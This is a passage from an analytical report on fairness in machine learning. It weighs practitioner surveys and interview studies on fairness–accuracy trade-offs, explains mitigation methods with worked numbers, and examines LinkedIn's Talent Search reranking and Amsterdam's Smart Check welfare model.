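A more recent survey found a higher figure, but it asked a looser question. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 people who worked with machine learning in Dutch public health research. The survey, which ran from February to August 2025, listed several types of algorithmic bias and asked which ones respondents had observed "in Public Health research". Only 22% said they had observed none, and 44% had seen predictions that were more accurate for some demographic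 groups than for others.

The phrase covers a whole field, so respondents could tick a bias they had seen in somebody else's study. The list probably also reminded some of them of problems they had forgotten. In the early interviews by Holstein and colleagues, some product managers first said they had met no fairness issues, then realised under further questioning that they had. Giving respondents examples will usually increase the number of problems they report.

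### Teams that test for unfairness

Surveys also differ on how many teams look for unfairness. Holstein and colleagues asked roughly 70 people, about a quarter of their sample, how accurate it was to say that their teams ran automated fairness tests, and 20% answered very or extremely accurate. For having fairness metrics, the figure was 23%. In Oldfield's repeat of the survey, 30% (about six people) had such metrics.

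The share of Dutch public health research groups that report testing for unfairness depends on what counts as a test. Altamirano and colleagues asked how research groups assessed bias and let respondents choose several answers. 67% of respondents said they checked how results varied for underrepresented groups, and 52% mentioned informal discussions. Only 14% used fairness metrics or other advanced statistical methods, and 12% had no measures in place.

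The stricter definition is more useful for finding conflicts. A check on underrepresented groups may show that a model performs badly for some of them, but it won't necessarily show whether equalising false positive rates would make flags less reliable, or how much a different threshold would reduce accuracy.

Teams seem to do even less after a project is under way. In the same survey, 81% of respondents reported no or minimal monitoring of fairness. Neglect may explain some of this, but the question covered both "ongoing fairness monitoring and stakeholder training on bias", so a team with good monitoring and no training might have answered "minimal". More than half of the respondents were also academics, who may have finished a study without their model ever going into use. The other 14 of the 73 respondents (19%) reported at least moderate activity. The paper's text gives 11%, which is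 the share reporting strong or full activity.

In some surveys the respondents look far more experienced. Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, analysed answers from 117 practitioners recruited on Prolific. About 60% or more of the practitioners had some experience with each of the five fairness toolkits the survey named, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn.

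The survey doesn't show that most developers use fairness tools, because the researchers wanted people who already had experience with fairness. Of the 177 respondents who had developed machine-learning systems, 32 (18%) had never worked on a project where fairness was a requirement, and the researchers discarded their answers. The true share among all developers is probably much higher than 18%, because the researchers had also asked people without such experience not to take part.

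Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, came closer to measuring routine work. They collected 28 practices from the research literature, such as balancing the training data between groups, and asked practitioners to rate how often they applied each one. On a scale from very low to very high, the ratings mostly centred on "average". Because "average" isn't a share of projects, a developer who balances data on every second project and one who does it once a year could both choose it.

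Some of the practices are also ordinary engineering. A developer may balance a dataset simply to make the model more accurate. The survey's 155 responses came from three questionnaires, and people could answer more than one, so there may have been fewer than 155 respondents. Each practice got at most 56 ratings.

The same practitioners rated the effort each practice required, and their ratings ranged from average to high. This is indirect evidence of a conflict with efficiency, since the work may strain deadlines and budgets even where it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the ratings don't show what a team gave up to do the work, or whether it improved the model enough to justify the effort.

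### Willingness to give up accuracy

The highest figures come from asking people what they would do. Altamirano and colleagues described an imaginary health app that gives lifestyle advice but makes fewer recommendations to people in poorer neighbourhoods. They asked whether respondents would reduce the accuracy of the recommendations to give all income groups equal access.

| Answer | Respondents |
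|---|---|
| No reduction | 7 (10%) |
| Small reduction | 45 (62%) |
| Moderate reduction | 16 (22%) |
| Significant reduction | 4 (6%) |
| Severe reduction | 0 |

The paper's main figure is that 84% would accept some loss, but this includes only those who would accept a small or moderate one. Adding the four people who would accept a significant loss brings the total to 90%.

The survey question assumes a trade-off and asks people how they would settle it, so it can't show how often trade-offs arise. Four of the five answers accept some loss, and the survey doesn't define a "small" reduction in accuracy. The stakes are also low, since a slightly less suitable exercise tip does little harm. Respondents might have been much less willing to accept a cancer model that missed more tumours.

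Other answers in the survey suggest that people describe better practice in hypothetical cases than they follow in their own work. When asked how they would report the app's bias in a scientific paper, all respondents said they would at least call for further research, and 26% would suggest or make detailed corrections. Yet 56% said their own groups reported algorithmic bias minimally or not at all in their papers. Some groups may have had no bias to report, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

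Ferrara and colleagues seem to have found the opposite attitude. They asked how important fairness was in different sectors compared with six other qualities, including accuracy, security and speed. Respondents put fairness below accuracy in most sectors, except law. Only 17 people answered for the group of sectors that includes finance and law, and 14 for the group that includes medicine, so the results are least reliable in the fields where algorithmic decisions often matter most.

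These findings are compatible, because a developer may think accuracy is more important than fairness overall and still give up a little accuracy to remove a large disparity. The questions also differed, since Ferrara and colleagues asked how a sector regards fairness, while the health-app question was about the respondent's own choice. Neither survey measured how much accuracy respondents would give up for a given gain in fairness, such as halving a gap in error rates, so it is hard to predict what either group would do on an actual project.

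### Why the figures can't be pooled

The table below gathers the main results. None of them is a count of conflicts.

| Survey | People who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | About 168 of 267 | 49% had found a possible fairness issue | Problems found |
| Holstein and colleagues | About 70 of 267 | 20% ran automated fairness tests | Testing |
| Oldfield, repeat survey | 21 | 30% had fairness metrics | Testing |
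| Oldfield, second survey | About 19 practitioners | 47% had discovered fairness issues | Problems found |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 117, all with fairness experience | About 60% or more had experience with each of five toolkits | Testing, at some time |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 14 to 65 per group of sectors | Fairness ranked below accuracy in most sectors | Priorities |
| Voria and colleagues | 155 responses | "Average" use of 28 practices | Testing and repair, with no percentage |
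| Baldwin and colleagues | 414 | Familiarity with principles varied by role and region | Awareness |
| Altamirano and colleagues | 73 | 22% had observed no algorithmic bias in their field | Problems seen |
| Altamirano and colleagues | 73 | 14% used fairness metrics or similar methods | Testing |
| Altamirano and colleagues | 73 | 81% had no or minimal monitoring | Testing over time |
| Altamirano and colleagues | 72 | 90% would accept some loss of accuracy in an imaginary app | Willingness |

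Averaging the rows could mislead, even where they measure the same thing, because people chose to take part in these surveys and their reasons may have pushed the results in opposite directions. Holstein and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated to address fairness, and the same could easily be true of people who answer a fairness survey. Such people are more likely to have looked for problems and found them.

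On the other hand, people with something embarrassing to report may avoid answering surveys. Some practitioners told Oldfield that their companies might disapprove of them answering her first survey. They were willing to take the second, whose title concerned perceptions of AI, even though it included some of the same questions. She looked separately at 17 practitioners in that position, and seven recalled discovering fairness issues. Not answering a survey doesn't mean that a team has had no problems, but 17 people are too few to show whether teams that don't answer have more problems than those that do.

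Paying respondents may attract people with less interest in the subject, but their work experience can be hard to verify. Of the 246 responses that Voria and colleagues collected through Prolific, 71 came from people who said they had no experience in machine-learning engineering. Ferrara and colleagues removed ten responses that a language model had probably written. Both teams checked their data carefully but still had to take most respondents' word for what they had done at work.

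People may also overstate what they know or do, especially when the subject is discrimination. In the survey by Voria and colleagues, respondents chose "I have no idea" for only about 4% to 5% of ratings, even though many of the 28 practices come from specialist research. The researchers took this as a sign of expertise, but respondents could equally have been guessing rather than admitting they didn't recognise a practice.

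A larger difficulty is that a team can't report a conflict it has never looked for. Suppose a company compares groups in a share t of its projects, and that a share c of those comparisons reveal a conflict. The share of all projects with a reported conflict is then

t × c.

One company might compare groups in every project and find a conflict in 20% of them. Another might compare groups in only a fifth of its projects and find a conflict in 60% of those, which is 12% of all its projects. The second company looks better only because it seldom checks. If it began checking every project, its reported conflicts would probably rise sharply, even if its models had improved in the meantime.

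Some teams can't easily check because they don't have the data. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed could get demographic information only for a whole region or organisation, if at all. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, typically can't collect data on pupils' race or sex because of privacy law or school policy. Of the survey respondents asked about this, 70% said tools for auditing without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

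### A plausible range, and how to narrow it

Finding a fairness problem is common among people willing to answer a survey about fairness. In two of the surveys, just under half of those asked directly about their own team or products reported one. Across the whole of the largest sample, the figure lies between 31% and 68%, depending on how the people who weren't asked would have answered. Formal testing appears to be less common, at roughly 14% to 30% in the surveys that did not select people for their experience with fairness. These ranges describe the respondents, and Altamirano and colleagues state that their own figures do not estimate how common anything is among researchers in general.

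The surveys don't support any percentage for how often developers meet the conflict. Practitioners do recognise it, and one respondent to the survey by Ferrara and colleagues wrote that ensuring equal approval rates for loans may require sacrificing some accuracy. But these answers would look much the same whether the conflict arose in a small minority of projects or in most of them.

Any percentage would also depend on how large a loss must be to count. Nearly all lenders that have to equalise approval rates would meet the conflict if every loss counted, but it might be rare if only losses above two percentage points of accuracy counted.

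A better study would therefore sample projects instead of people and define the conflict in advance. Researchers could draw projects at random from a public list, such as the Dutch government's register of algorithms, or from the model inventories that large lenders keep. If the conflict arose in close to 50% of projects, a sample of about 100 would give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and about 385 would reduce it to five.

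For each project, the researchers would need the test data and the alternative models the team had considered. They would compare the groups themselves, so that a team's failure to test wouldn't hide a conflict. They might count a conflict if no available alternative halved the gap between groups without losing more than, say, half a percentage point of accuracy. They should repeat the count for several fairness measures, and for cost as well as accuracy. They should separately record conflicts that better labels or more data might remove.

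Researchers could then ask each team which conflicts it remembered. Comparing the answers with the measurements would show how many conflicts existed, how many the developers had noticed and how many they were willing to report. Companies would be more likely to cooperate if a regulator or independent auditor collected the data and published only totals. Biased labels could still distort the measurements.

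It would be cheaper to change the questionnaire. Researchers could ask each developer about the last model their team deployed: whether anyone compared its results across groups, whether they found a gap, what they tried, and what happened to accuracy, cost and the number of cases handled. Asking about the latest project would stop developers from picking the most memorable one. The questionnaire should also let them answer that nobody checked, so researchers don't count those projects as free of conflict.

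## How project teams settle the conflict

Interviews give some idea of what happens when developers have to choose between fairness and efficiency, though surveys can't establish how often they do. Teams settle much of the conflict through smaller decisions about what the client wants, which data to collect and when to release the product, and rarely make the choice all at once. The people making these smaller decisions may not think of them as being about fairness.

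Two interview studies together cover most stages of a project. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so their sample probably has a smaller share of fairness enthusiasts than the surveys do. One participant had never heard of fairness in this sense, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) spoke in 2022 to 11 people at seven large technology companies. All of them built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or videos that each user sees.

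### Who notices and who decides

A project normally begins with requirements, a list of what the finished system has to do. When Boufaied and colleagues asked practitioners how they arrived at fairness requirements, 11 described inspecting or cleaning the data, ten described talking to clients, supervisors or experts, and only one described starting from a fairness metric. Most teams therefore start building before anyone has said how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or how much accuracy they would give up to close it.

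When people do agree on something, they often don't write it down. Ten of the 26 said that their organisations did not officially document fairness requirements, and one explained that everything happened in internal meetings. A developer who joins later may have no way of knowing that a colleague left out a variable for the sake of fairness, and may put it back to improve the predictions.

The first signs of trouble usually come from the data. An engineer on a project in Ecuador found that a model often failed to recognise people with dark skin, because its American training images did not resemble Black Ecuadorians. Her company had its own staff create and label more images. This presumably made the model both fairer and more accurate, so the conflict was between fairness and cost. She also said that her team did not measure fairness and that its big concern was performance, so the team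 may have fixed the problem mainly because it hurt performance.

A conflict that doesn't show up as poor performance is easier to miss. Only three of the 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics, while 11 relied on ordinary measures such as overall accuracy and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. Suppose a model is right for 92% of a group of 900 people and 72% of a group of 100. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a team that looks only at that number has no reason to investigate.

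Large companies often have specialists who check for fairness problems. All 11 of the recommender developers worked at companies with a fairness team, usually called something like "Responsible AI". But these teams typically gave feedback after the developers had built the model and begun testing it on real users. Some feedback concerned a version that the developers had already replaced. One developer said he sometimes agreed with a criticism but could not fix the problem.

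Most of the developers could decide for themselves whether to act on the feedback. However, the company's lawyers reviewed their requests for data at the start of a project, and a refusal was final. The developers did not resent this, and several wished that the fairness team's guidance were as clear.

After launch, developers took turns being on call in case the model broke down, but they did not treat unfairness as an emergency. Nine of the 11 spent about 5% of their working time, roughly two hours a week, on reducing bias, and the other two spent up to 10%. Seven said more time on this would be useful but had no strong wish to spend it. One explained that improving the metrics his organisation considered important had more impact.

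The engineer who built the model often has to decide whether a fairness problem is worth fixing, and that engineer's managers judge the work by something other than fairness. Yan and colleagues interviewed a small group several years ago. A poor video recommendation matters less than a refused loan, so a bank may give its fairness reviewers more power. But the interviews suggest that having such reviewers doesn't settle who wins when they disagree with a product team.

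### What gives way under pressure

Boufaied and colleagues asked directly how practitioners traded fairness off against performance, usability and deadlines. They sorted the answers into three groups.

| Treatment of fairness | Practitioners | What they did under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from decisions | 16 | Put performance, usability or the deadline first, and dealt with fairness only if the client explicitly required it |
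| Negotiable | 6 | Asked the customer for more time if the problem was serious, or delivered on time and reported what they had not fixed |
| A core value | 4 | Extended the deadline until they had checked fairness |

A team that delivers on time and discloses the system's problems is more honest than one that delivers and says nothing, since the customer can then decide whether to use the system. But the warning goes to a supervisor or customer, who may have little to lose, and not to the people the system may wrongly refuse or investigate.

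Practitioners split similarly on a second question, about what to do when a product still lacked a promised feature. Sixteen would build the feature before working on fairness, five would put fairness first or give both equal weight, three ignored fairness altogether, and two would decide case by case. One researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

Some of the 16 practitioners who excluded fairness may have had no conflict to settle. One developer the researchers cite said his project had no fairness requirement, so there was no trade-off to make. Others in the sample worked on subjects such as remote sensing, wireless communication and optic detection, where a model may not make decisions about people. The classification is also a little uncertain, because two practitioners appear as examples of both the "negotiable" and the "excluded" approach.

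The answers from the four who called fairness a core value need similar caution. At least two of them had defined fairness as using unbiased data or data balanced across all classes. A model trained on balanced data can still have very different false positive rates for two groups if their base rates differ. These four reported giving up time, but none described accepting a less accurate model to narrow such a gap.

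A team can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a fairer model and still have no reason to accept the loss. The most telling example may be a data science manager in North America whose team measured demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration, and plotted the frontier between fairness and accuracy. He was much better equipped than anyone else in the study. Even so, the researchers list him among those who excluded fairness when deadlines were tight, and he said it would lose priority unless someone framed it as a product requirement.

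Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for her doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Algorithm*, and concluded that organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Practitioners often had to justify fairness work to colleagues focused on deadlines and budgets, and their intention to design responsibly weakened as projects went on. Several wanted common standards like those in the EU's AI Act, because voluntary principles left each team to define fairness for itself.

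Malone-Gawu assumed from the start that institutions favour efficiency over fairness, so it is not very surprising that her interviews confirmed it. But her account is consistent with the other two studies. In all three, employers seldom forbid fairness work but often fail to reward it or allow time for it.

Many of these conflicts are what Whittlestone and colleagues called dilemmas in practice, because the practitioners often lacked the time to find out how much less accurate a fairer model would be.

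### When nobody knows who is in which group

A team can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them. Seven of the recommender developers said their companies did not share sensitive information such as users' race or gender with them. Privacy rules protect users, but they also prevent the developers from seeing whether a more accurate model works worse for some groups.

LinkedIn has a related problem, because only about 6% of its US members have disclosed their race or ethnicity, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The company therefore estimates members' race or ethnicity for testing. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, the method combines surnames, location and the answers members have given. It estimates the probability that a member belongs to each group instead of assigning the member to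 one. LinkedIn encrypts these estimates and discards them once it has the totals.

Estimates like these make it possible to test for unfairness, but mistakes in them tend to hide it. Suppose an employer shortlists 30% of a majority of 900 people and 20% of a minority of 100, a true gap of ten percentage points. Suppose also that the auditor has to guess each person's group and gets 10% of each group wrong.

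| | Truly minority | Truly majority | Measured shortlisting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority | 90 | 90 | 25% |
| Labelled majority | 10 | 810 | 29.9% |

Half the people labelled as minority actually belong to the majority, simply because the majority is so much larger. The measured gap is 4.9 points, less than half the real one, although the labels are 90% accurate. In general, if the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by

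P(minority | labelled minority) − P(minority | labelled majority).

Here that is 0.50 − 0.01, or 0.49. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by this number to recover the true gap. Without them, an auditor may measure a ten-point gap as about five points and conclude that it is tolerable, and the team will never find out what it would have had to give up to close the true gap. The measured gap can also be too large if the labeling mistakes are related to the decision. This might happen if employers discriminate mainly against people with distinctive names, because a name-based method labels those people correctly.

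Missing data about people's groups also limits how teams can make a model fairer. Each standard method requires this data at some stage, though the stage varies by method.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can change the data, the training process or the decisions made from the finished model.

The gentlest approach is to reweight the training data, so that some records count for more than others. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans. In Group A, 70% of borrowers repaid, and in Group B, 50% did. The developer gives each record the weight

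(share of records in the group × share of records with the outcome) ÷ share of records with both.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |
| Group A, defaulted | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Group B, repaid | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Group B, defaulted | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |

After weighting, 62% of borrowers in each group appear to have repaid. The developer then trains the model as usual. Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare model.

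Reweighting takes little effort, and the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision. But if the original records were accurate, the weights distort the data the model learns from. To the extent that a borrower's group can be inferred from the inputs, the model will tend to overestimate repayment in Group B and underestimate it in Group A, which makes it less well calibrated. If the records were biased against Group B, the weights may make the model's estimates more accurate. Reweighting also doesn't guarantee equal approval rates, because the groups may still differ in income or other inputs that predict repayment.

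Constrained training gives the developer more control. The developer adds a penalty for unfairness, so that instead of error alone, training minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in approval rates and λ is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose only three models are possible. One has an error of 10% and a gap of 12 points, another an error of 11% and a gap of 5, and the last an error of 13% and no gap. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is too small to matter and training picks the most accurate model. At 0.2 it picks the middle one, and at 0.5 the one without a gap.

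A team that sets λ to 0.2 treats five points of gap as equal to one point of error. That is a moral and commercial judgement, but in the code it looks like any other technical setting, and an engineer could choose it without asking anyone. A more open method is to train models with many values of λ, plot each model's error and gap, and let someone with authority choose among them.

The lender loses some accuracy with constrained training and may also find its decisions harder to explain, especially if the model has learned the hidden group thresholds that Wilms and Heitz described. The developer should check the gap again on fresh data, as with a model chosen from many.

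The most direct approach is to leave the model alone and set a separate threshold for each group, using recent cases with known outcomes. Rodolfa and colleagues did this for their four public programmes. It requires no retraining, and an agency can undo it in minutes. But the agency must know each person's group when it makes a decision, and it is openly giving up the use of one rule for everyone.

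Adjusting thresholds alone may not achieve equalised odds, which requires both true and false positive rates to match across groups. Suppose a fraud model catches 80% of fraudsters in Group A and 70% in Group B, and wrongly flags 20% of honest people in both. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method lets the system make some decisions at random. Here, it could ignore the scores of a random sixth of Group A and flag 20% of those people at random. Group A's true positive rate would then fall to 70% while its false positive rate stayed at 20%.

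The rates now match because the system has become worse at catching fraud in Group A, and nobody in Group B is better off. A team in this position would do better to find out why the model works less well for Group B, if it has the time and data.

### LinkedIn's separation of model and product

LinkedIn has tried both to change its decisions directly and to divide the problem between teams. Its Talent Search tool lets recruiters search for candidates and ranks the results. A model scores each candidate on how well qualified they seem and how likely they are to respond to the recruiter. By 2019 the company had added a step that reordered the results by gender.

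If 40% of the people matching a search are women, this step aims for 40% women at every point in the list, to within one person, so the first ten results should include four women. The program fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate from whichever group is furthest below its share. It never compares a man's score with a woman's, which amounts to a separate threshold for each gender. A candidate can therefore appear above someone of the other gender who has a higher score.

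LinkedIn's engineers reported that, after the reordering, the worse-represented gender went from about 77% to about 99% of its expected share of the first 100 places, on average. They also reported no harm to the company's business metrics, but each candidate who moved up the list pushed someone else down.

Behzad and colleagues tested the tool from outside in early 2025. They gathered rankings of about 26,000 candidates and inferred gender mostly from first names, which agreed with hand labelling 95% of the time. In nearly every search for a specific position, women were underrepresented in the first 25 places, but the imbalance had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page. At each page break in the first 100 results, the average shortfall was significantly larger than LinkedIn had reported. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women in the first 50 places were also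 about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of them.

The researchers think the shrinking imbalance suggests that LinkedIn still reorders results by group. That inference is fairly weak, because the imbalance must shrink to zero by the end of any list. Six of their eight most complete searches returned fewer than 200 people, so by rank 100 a reader had seen over half the candidates. The shortage of women at the top is harder to explain if the 2019 method still works as LinkedIn described it. LinkedIn may have changed the method, or it may balance a different list from the one the researchers could see with their limited account type.

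In 2023, LinkedIn published a framework that separates two expectations. The AI model must treat people equally, and the product as a whole should lead to equitable outcomes. Engineers are responsible for equal treatment, while the company pursues equity through a separate product strategy. LinkedIn presented this separation as a way to avoid imposing a trade-off between equal treatment and equity.

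One practical advantage of the framework is that engineers know what they have to test, which the recommender developers found missing in their companies. It also encourages companies to look for remedies outside the model, where some of the best ones may be. LinkedIn had already introduced one such remedy, a tool called Diversity Nudges that encourages recruiters to consider a more gender-balanced set of candidates. Fortune (2022) reported that the tool could address only the balance between men and women, because LinkedIn lacked enough data on race, age and sexuality.

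Whether the framework resolves the conflict depends on what the product team can do. Suppose a search returns 200 people, 80 of them women, but only six of the first 25 are women. The scores are calibrated for both genders, so the engineers have met one common standard of equal treatment, but the product team wants a more equitable first page.

One option is to persuade the recruiter to widen the search to another city or a related job title. If that brings in strong female candidates the recruiter had overlooked, the results page becomes more balanced without any change to the ranking rule, and the recruiter may make a better hire. In that case, the imbalance came from too narrow a search, and fairness and efficiency were not truly in conflict.

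But if the wider search doesn't help, the team has to reorder the results or accept the imbalance. The page has only 25 places, so giving four more to women takes four from men with higher scores, whether an engineer does it inside the model or a product manager does it afterwards. Candidates see only the final result, so they have no reason to care which team caused it. When places are scarce, the framework moves the conflict from the model to the product. That may still be an improvement if someone with wider responsibility now has to make the decision openly.

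The framework also leaves open which label the model should predict. Talent Search scores depend partly on how likely a candidate is to respond to recruiters. If women respond less often, perhaps because recruiters have sent them less suitable offers in the past, a calibrated model will rank them lower. The model would still pass an equal-treatment test based on the same responses.

It isn't clear whether LinkedIn still uses the framework. Sakshi Jain, a senior manager there, was to present it as the company's current approach in April 2024, according to *An IDEA Seminar* (2024), an announcement from the Molecular Foundry, a US research laboratory. LinkedIn seems not to have confirmed or withdrawn the framework by name since then, though its public statements are consistent with the part about equal treatment.

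Those statements came in late 2025, after women reported that their posts reached more people when they presented themselves as men. Jain wrote that the company's systems don't use age, race or gender to decide how visible posts or profiles are in the feed, The Independent reported. She also said that changing one's gender doesn't affect how content appears in search, according to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*. LinkedIn said it uses demographic data only for tests, such as checking whether posts by different creators "compete on equal footing", according to TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*.

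The women's trials were not controlled experiments, so they don't prove that the feed discriminates. But LinkedIn's answer doesn't rule out discrimination either, because topics and writing styles can act as proxies for gender. The statements are also about posts and the feed, so they don't establish whether Talent Search still uses gender to reorder candidates, as it did in 2019.

### Who should choose

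The choice often falls to an engineer or a client because nobody else has made it. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who interpreted fairness requirements, nine practitioners mentioned technical or subject experts, seven mentioned wider project teams, which sometimes included clients, and four mentioned managers. The roles described don't include the people the system would score.

Engineers are well placed to identify the alternatives. They can plot the frontier, and they may be the only people who know that a slightly different model would halve the gap. But knowing how much accuracy is lost at each point on the frontier isn't enough to decide which point is right. Clients have a better claim to decide, since they pay for the system and have to answer for its use. Their claim is weakened, though, because they receive most of the savings while other people suffer many of the mistakes.

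Engineers may also have different priorities from the public. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the US, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. On average, the practitioners considered values such as fairness and privacy less important than the representative sample did, and they emphasised different ones. Among the public, women and Black respondents rated these values as more important than others did, and liberal respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness.

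These ratings are some reason not to let practitioners speak for everyone. They are weaker evidence of what people would sacrifice, because a respondent can call a value very important without giving anything up. An experiment that forces people to choose between imperfect options comes closer to the real decision.

Kirk Bansak, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Elisabeth Paulson ran such an experiment for *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024). They asked 9,000 people to choose from pairs of imaginary decision-makers, who would decide either which defendants to release before trial or which bank loans to approve. The descriptions varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the resulting rate of crime or loan default, and the false positive rates for White people and for minorities. This let the researchers work out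 how much each feature, including the gap between the two false positive rates, influenced the choices.

When performance was the same, respondents tended to prefer humans. This preference came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world, while another group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to do better. Respondents weighted the measures of performance similarly for humans and algorithms, so much of the disagreement was about which would perform better rather than how to judge performance. Polling people only on whether they want an algorithm to judge loan applications will mix these two questions together. An organisation would learn more by publishing how its system and its staff perform, and then asking people which errors they mind most.

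Even a well-designed survey can justify only part of the decision. Suppose a town of 800 majority and 200 minority residents, all honest, has to choose between two systems for checking benefit claims. The first wrongly flags 5% of each group, 50 people in total. The second wrongly flags 2% of the majority and 12% of the minority, 40 people in total. If everyone votes for the system that is less likely to flag them, the second wins 800 to 200.

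The second system also makes fewer mistakes in total, and someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would face a lower average risk under it. Both points count in its favour, but neither justifies exposing a minority resident to six times her neighbour's risk. The majority can't waive her objection, however large it is and however sincerely its members answer the survey.

Surveys of public preferences also can't settle questions of fact, such as whether past fraud labels were biased or whether another month's work would produce a model that is better for both groups. Asking the public to choose between two bad systems may even lend support to an unnecessary trade-off.

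Preferences are most useful for setting trade-offs, such as how many days of delay for honest claimants are worth accepting to stop one fraudulent payment, or what value λ should have. No calculation can supply those numbers, and the people affected know things about the consequences that an engineer doesn't. A family that has gone a month without Child Benefit can explain the harm a false positive does. An organisation should give such people more attention than their numbers alone would warrant, because they will often be a small part of any representative sample.

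The interviews suggest that whoever makes the final decision needs the power to delay a release. The recommender developers could set aside advice from their fairness teams, but not a refusal from the lawyers. A client has similar power when it writes a contract. Many of the practitioners who excluded fairness would have dealt with it if the client had asked, so a public agency that buys a model could probably achieve a lot by stating in advance which groups the supplier must compare, which errors matter and how large a gap it will accept.

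## Amsterdam's welfare model: one system judged by several fairness measures

The city of Amsterdam did more about fairness than most of the teams in those interviews when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city chose a fairness measure, compared the model with its own caseworkers, tried to correct the gaps it found and tested the adjusted model on real applicants. It still abandoned the project in November 2023, four years after starting.

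The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists access to the model. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses those totals to judge the model by several fairness measures.

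### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. City staff projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

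Officials knew the risks from a national system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, which had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the false accusations in 2021.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected trait such as gender or nationality, and the developers also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flagged case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided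 on the benefit.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training data also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate.

### Four measures of the first model

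These are the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged by the model. But its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

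The city supplied totals for three datasets: the training and test data, a trial on earlier applications, and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports does not name the one behind these figures, but the base rates offer a clue. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrong flags, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of the group who didn't need investigating:

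- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%.
- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%.

Rates this high fit the past investigations used for training and testing much better than they fit ordinary applications. They could still come from the trial on earlier applications, because the non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, and Lighthouse reports a nearly identical gap of 30% for that trial.

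Chouldechova's identity shows where the 1.7 comes from. It is the product of three ratios between the groups:

1.67 (base rates) × 0.76 (reliability of flags) × 1.33 (true positive rates) = 1.70.

The difference in base rates would produce almost the whole gap by itself. The other two factors nearly cancel out, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were more reliable, but the model caught a larger share of the true cases among them (59%, compared with 44% for Dutch applicants).

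That doesn't show that non-Dutch applicants in general broke the rules more often, because the 60% and 47% describe only people whom caseworkers had already picked out. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, they would find violations in fewer of those cases, and the Dutch base rate would be lower even if both groups behaved identically. One group may also have been labeled more harshly. The figures are correct for this dataset, but the city can't determine from them whether its caseworkers or its applicants caused the difference.

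### Why the city chose false positive share

An investigation can be distressing even if the city then approves the application. Amsterdam therefore chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly on every group. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

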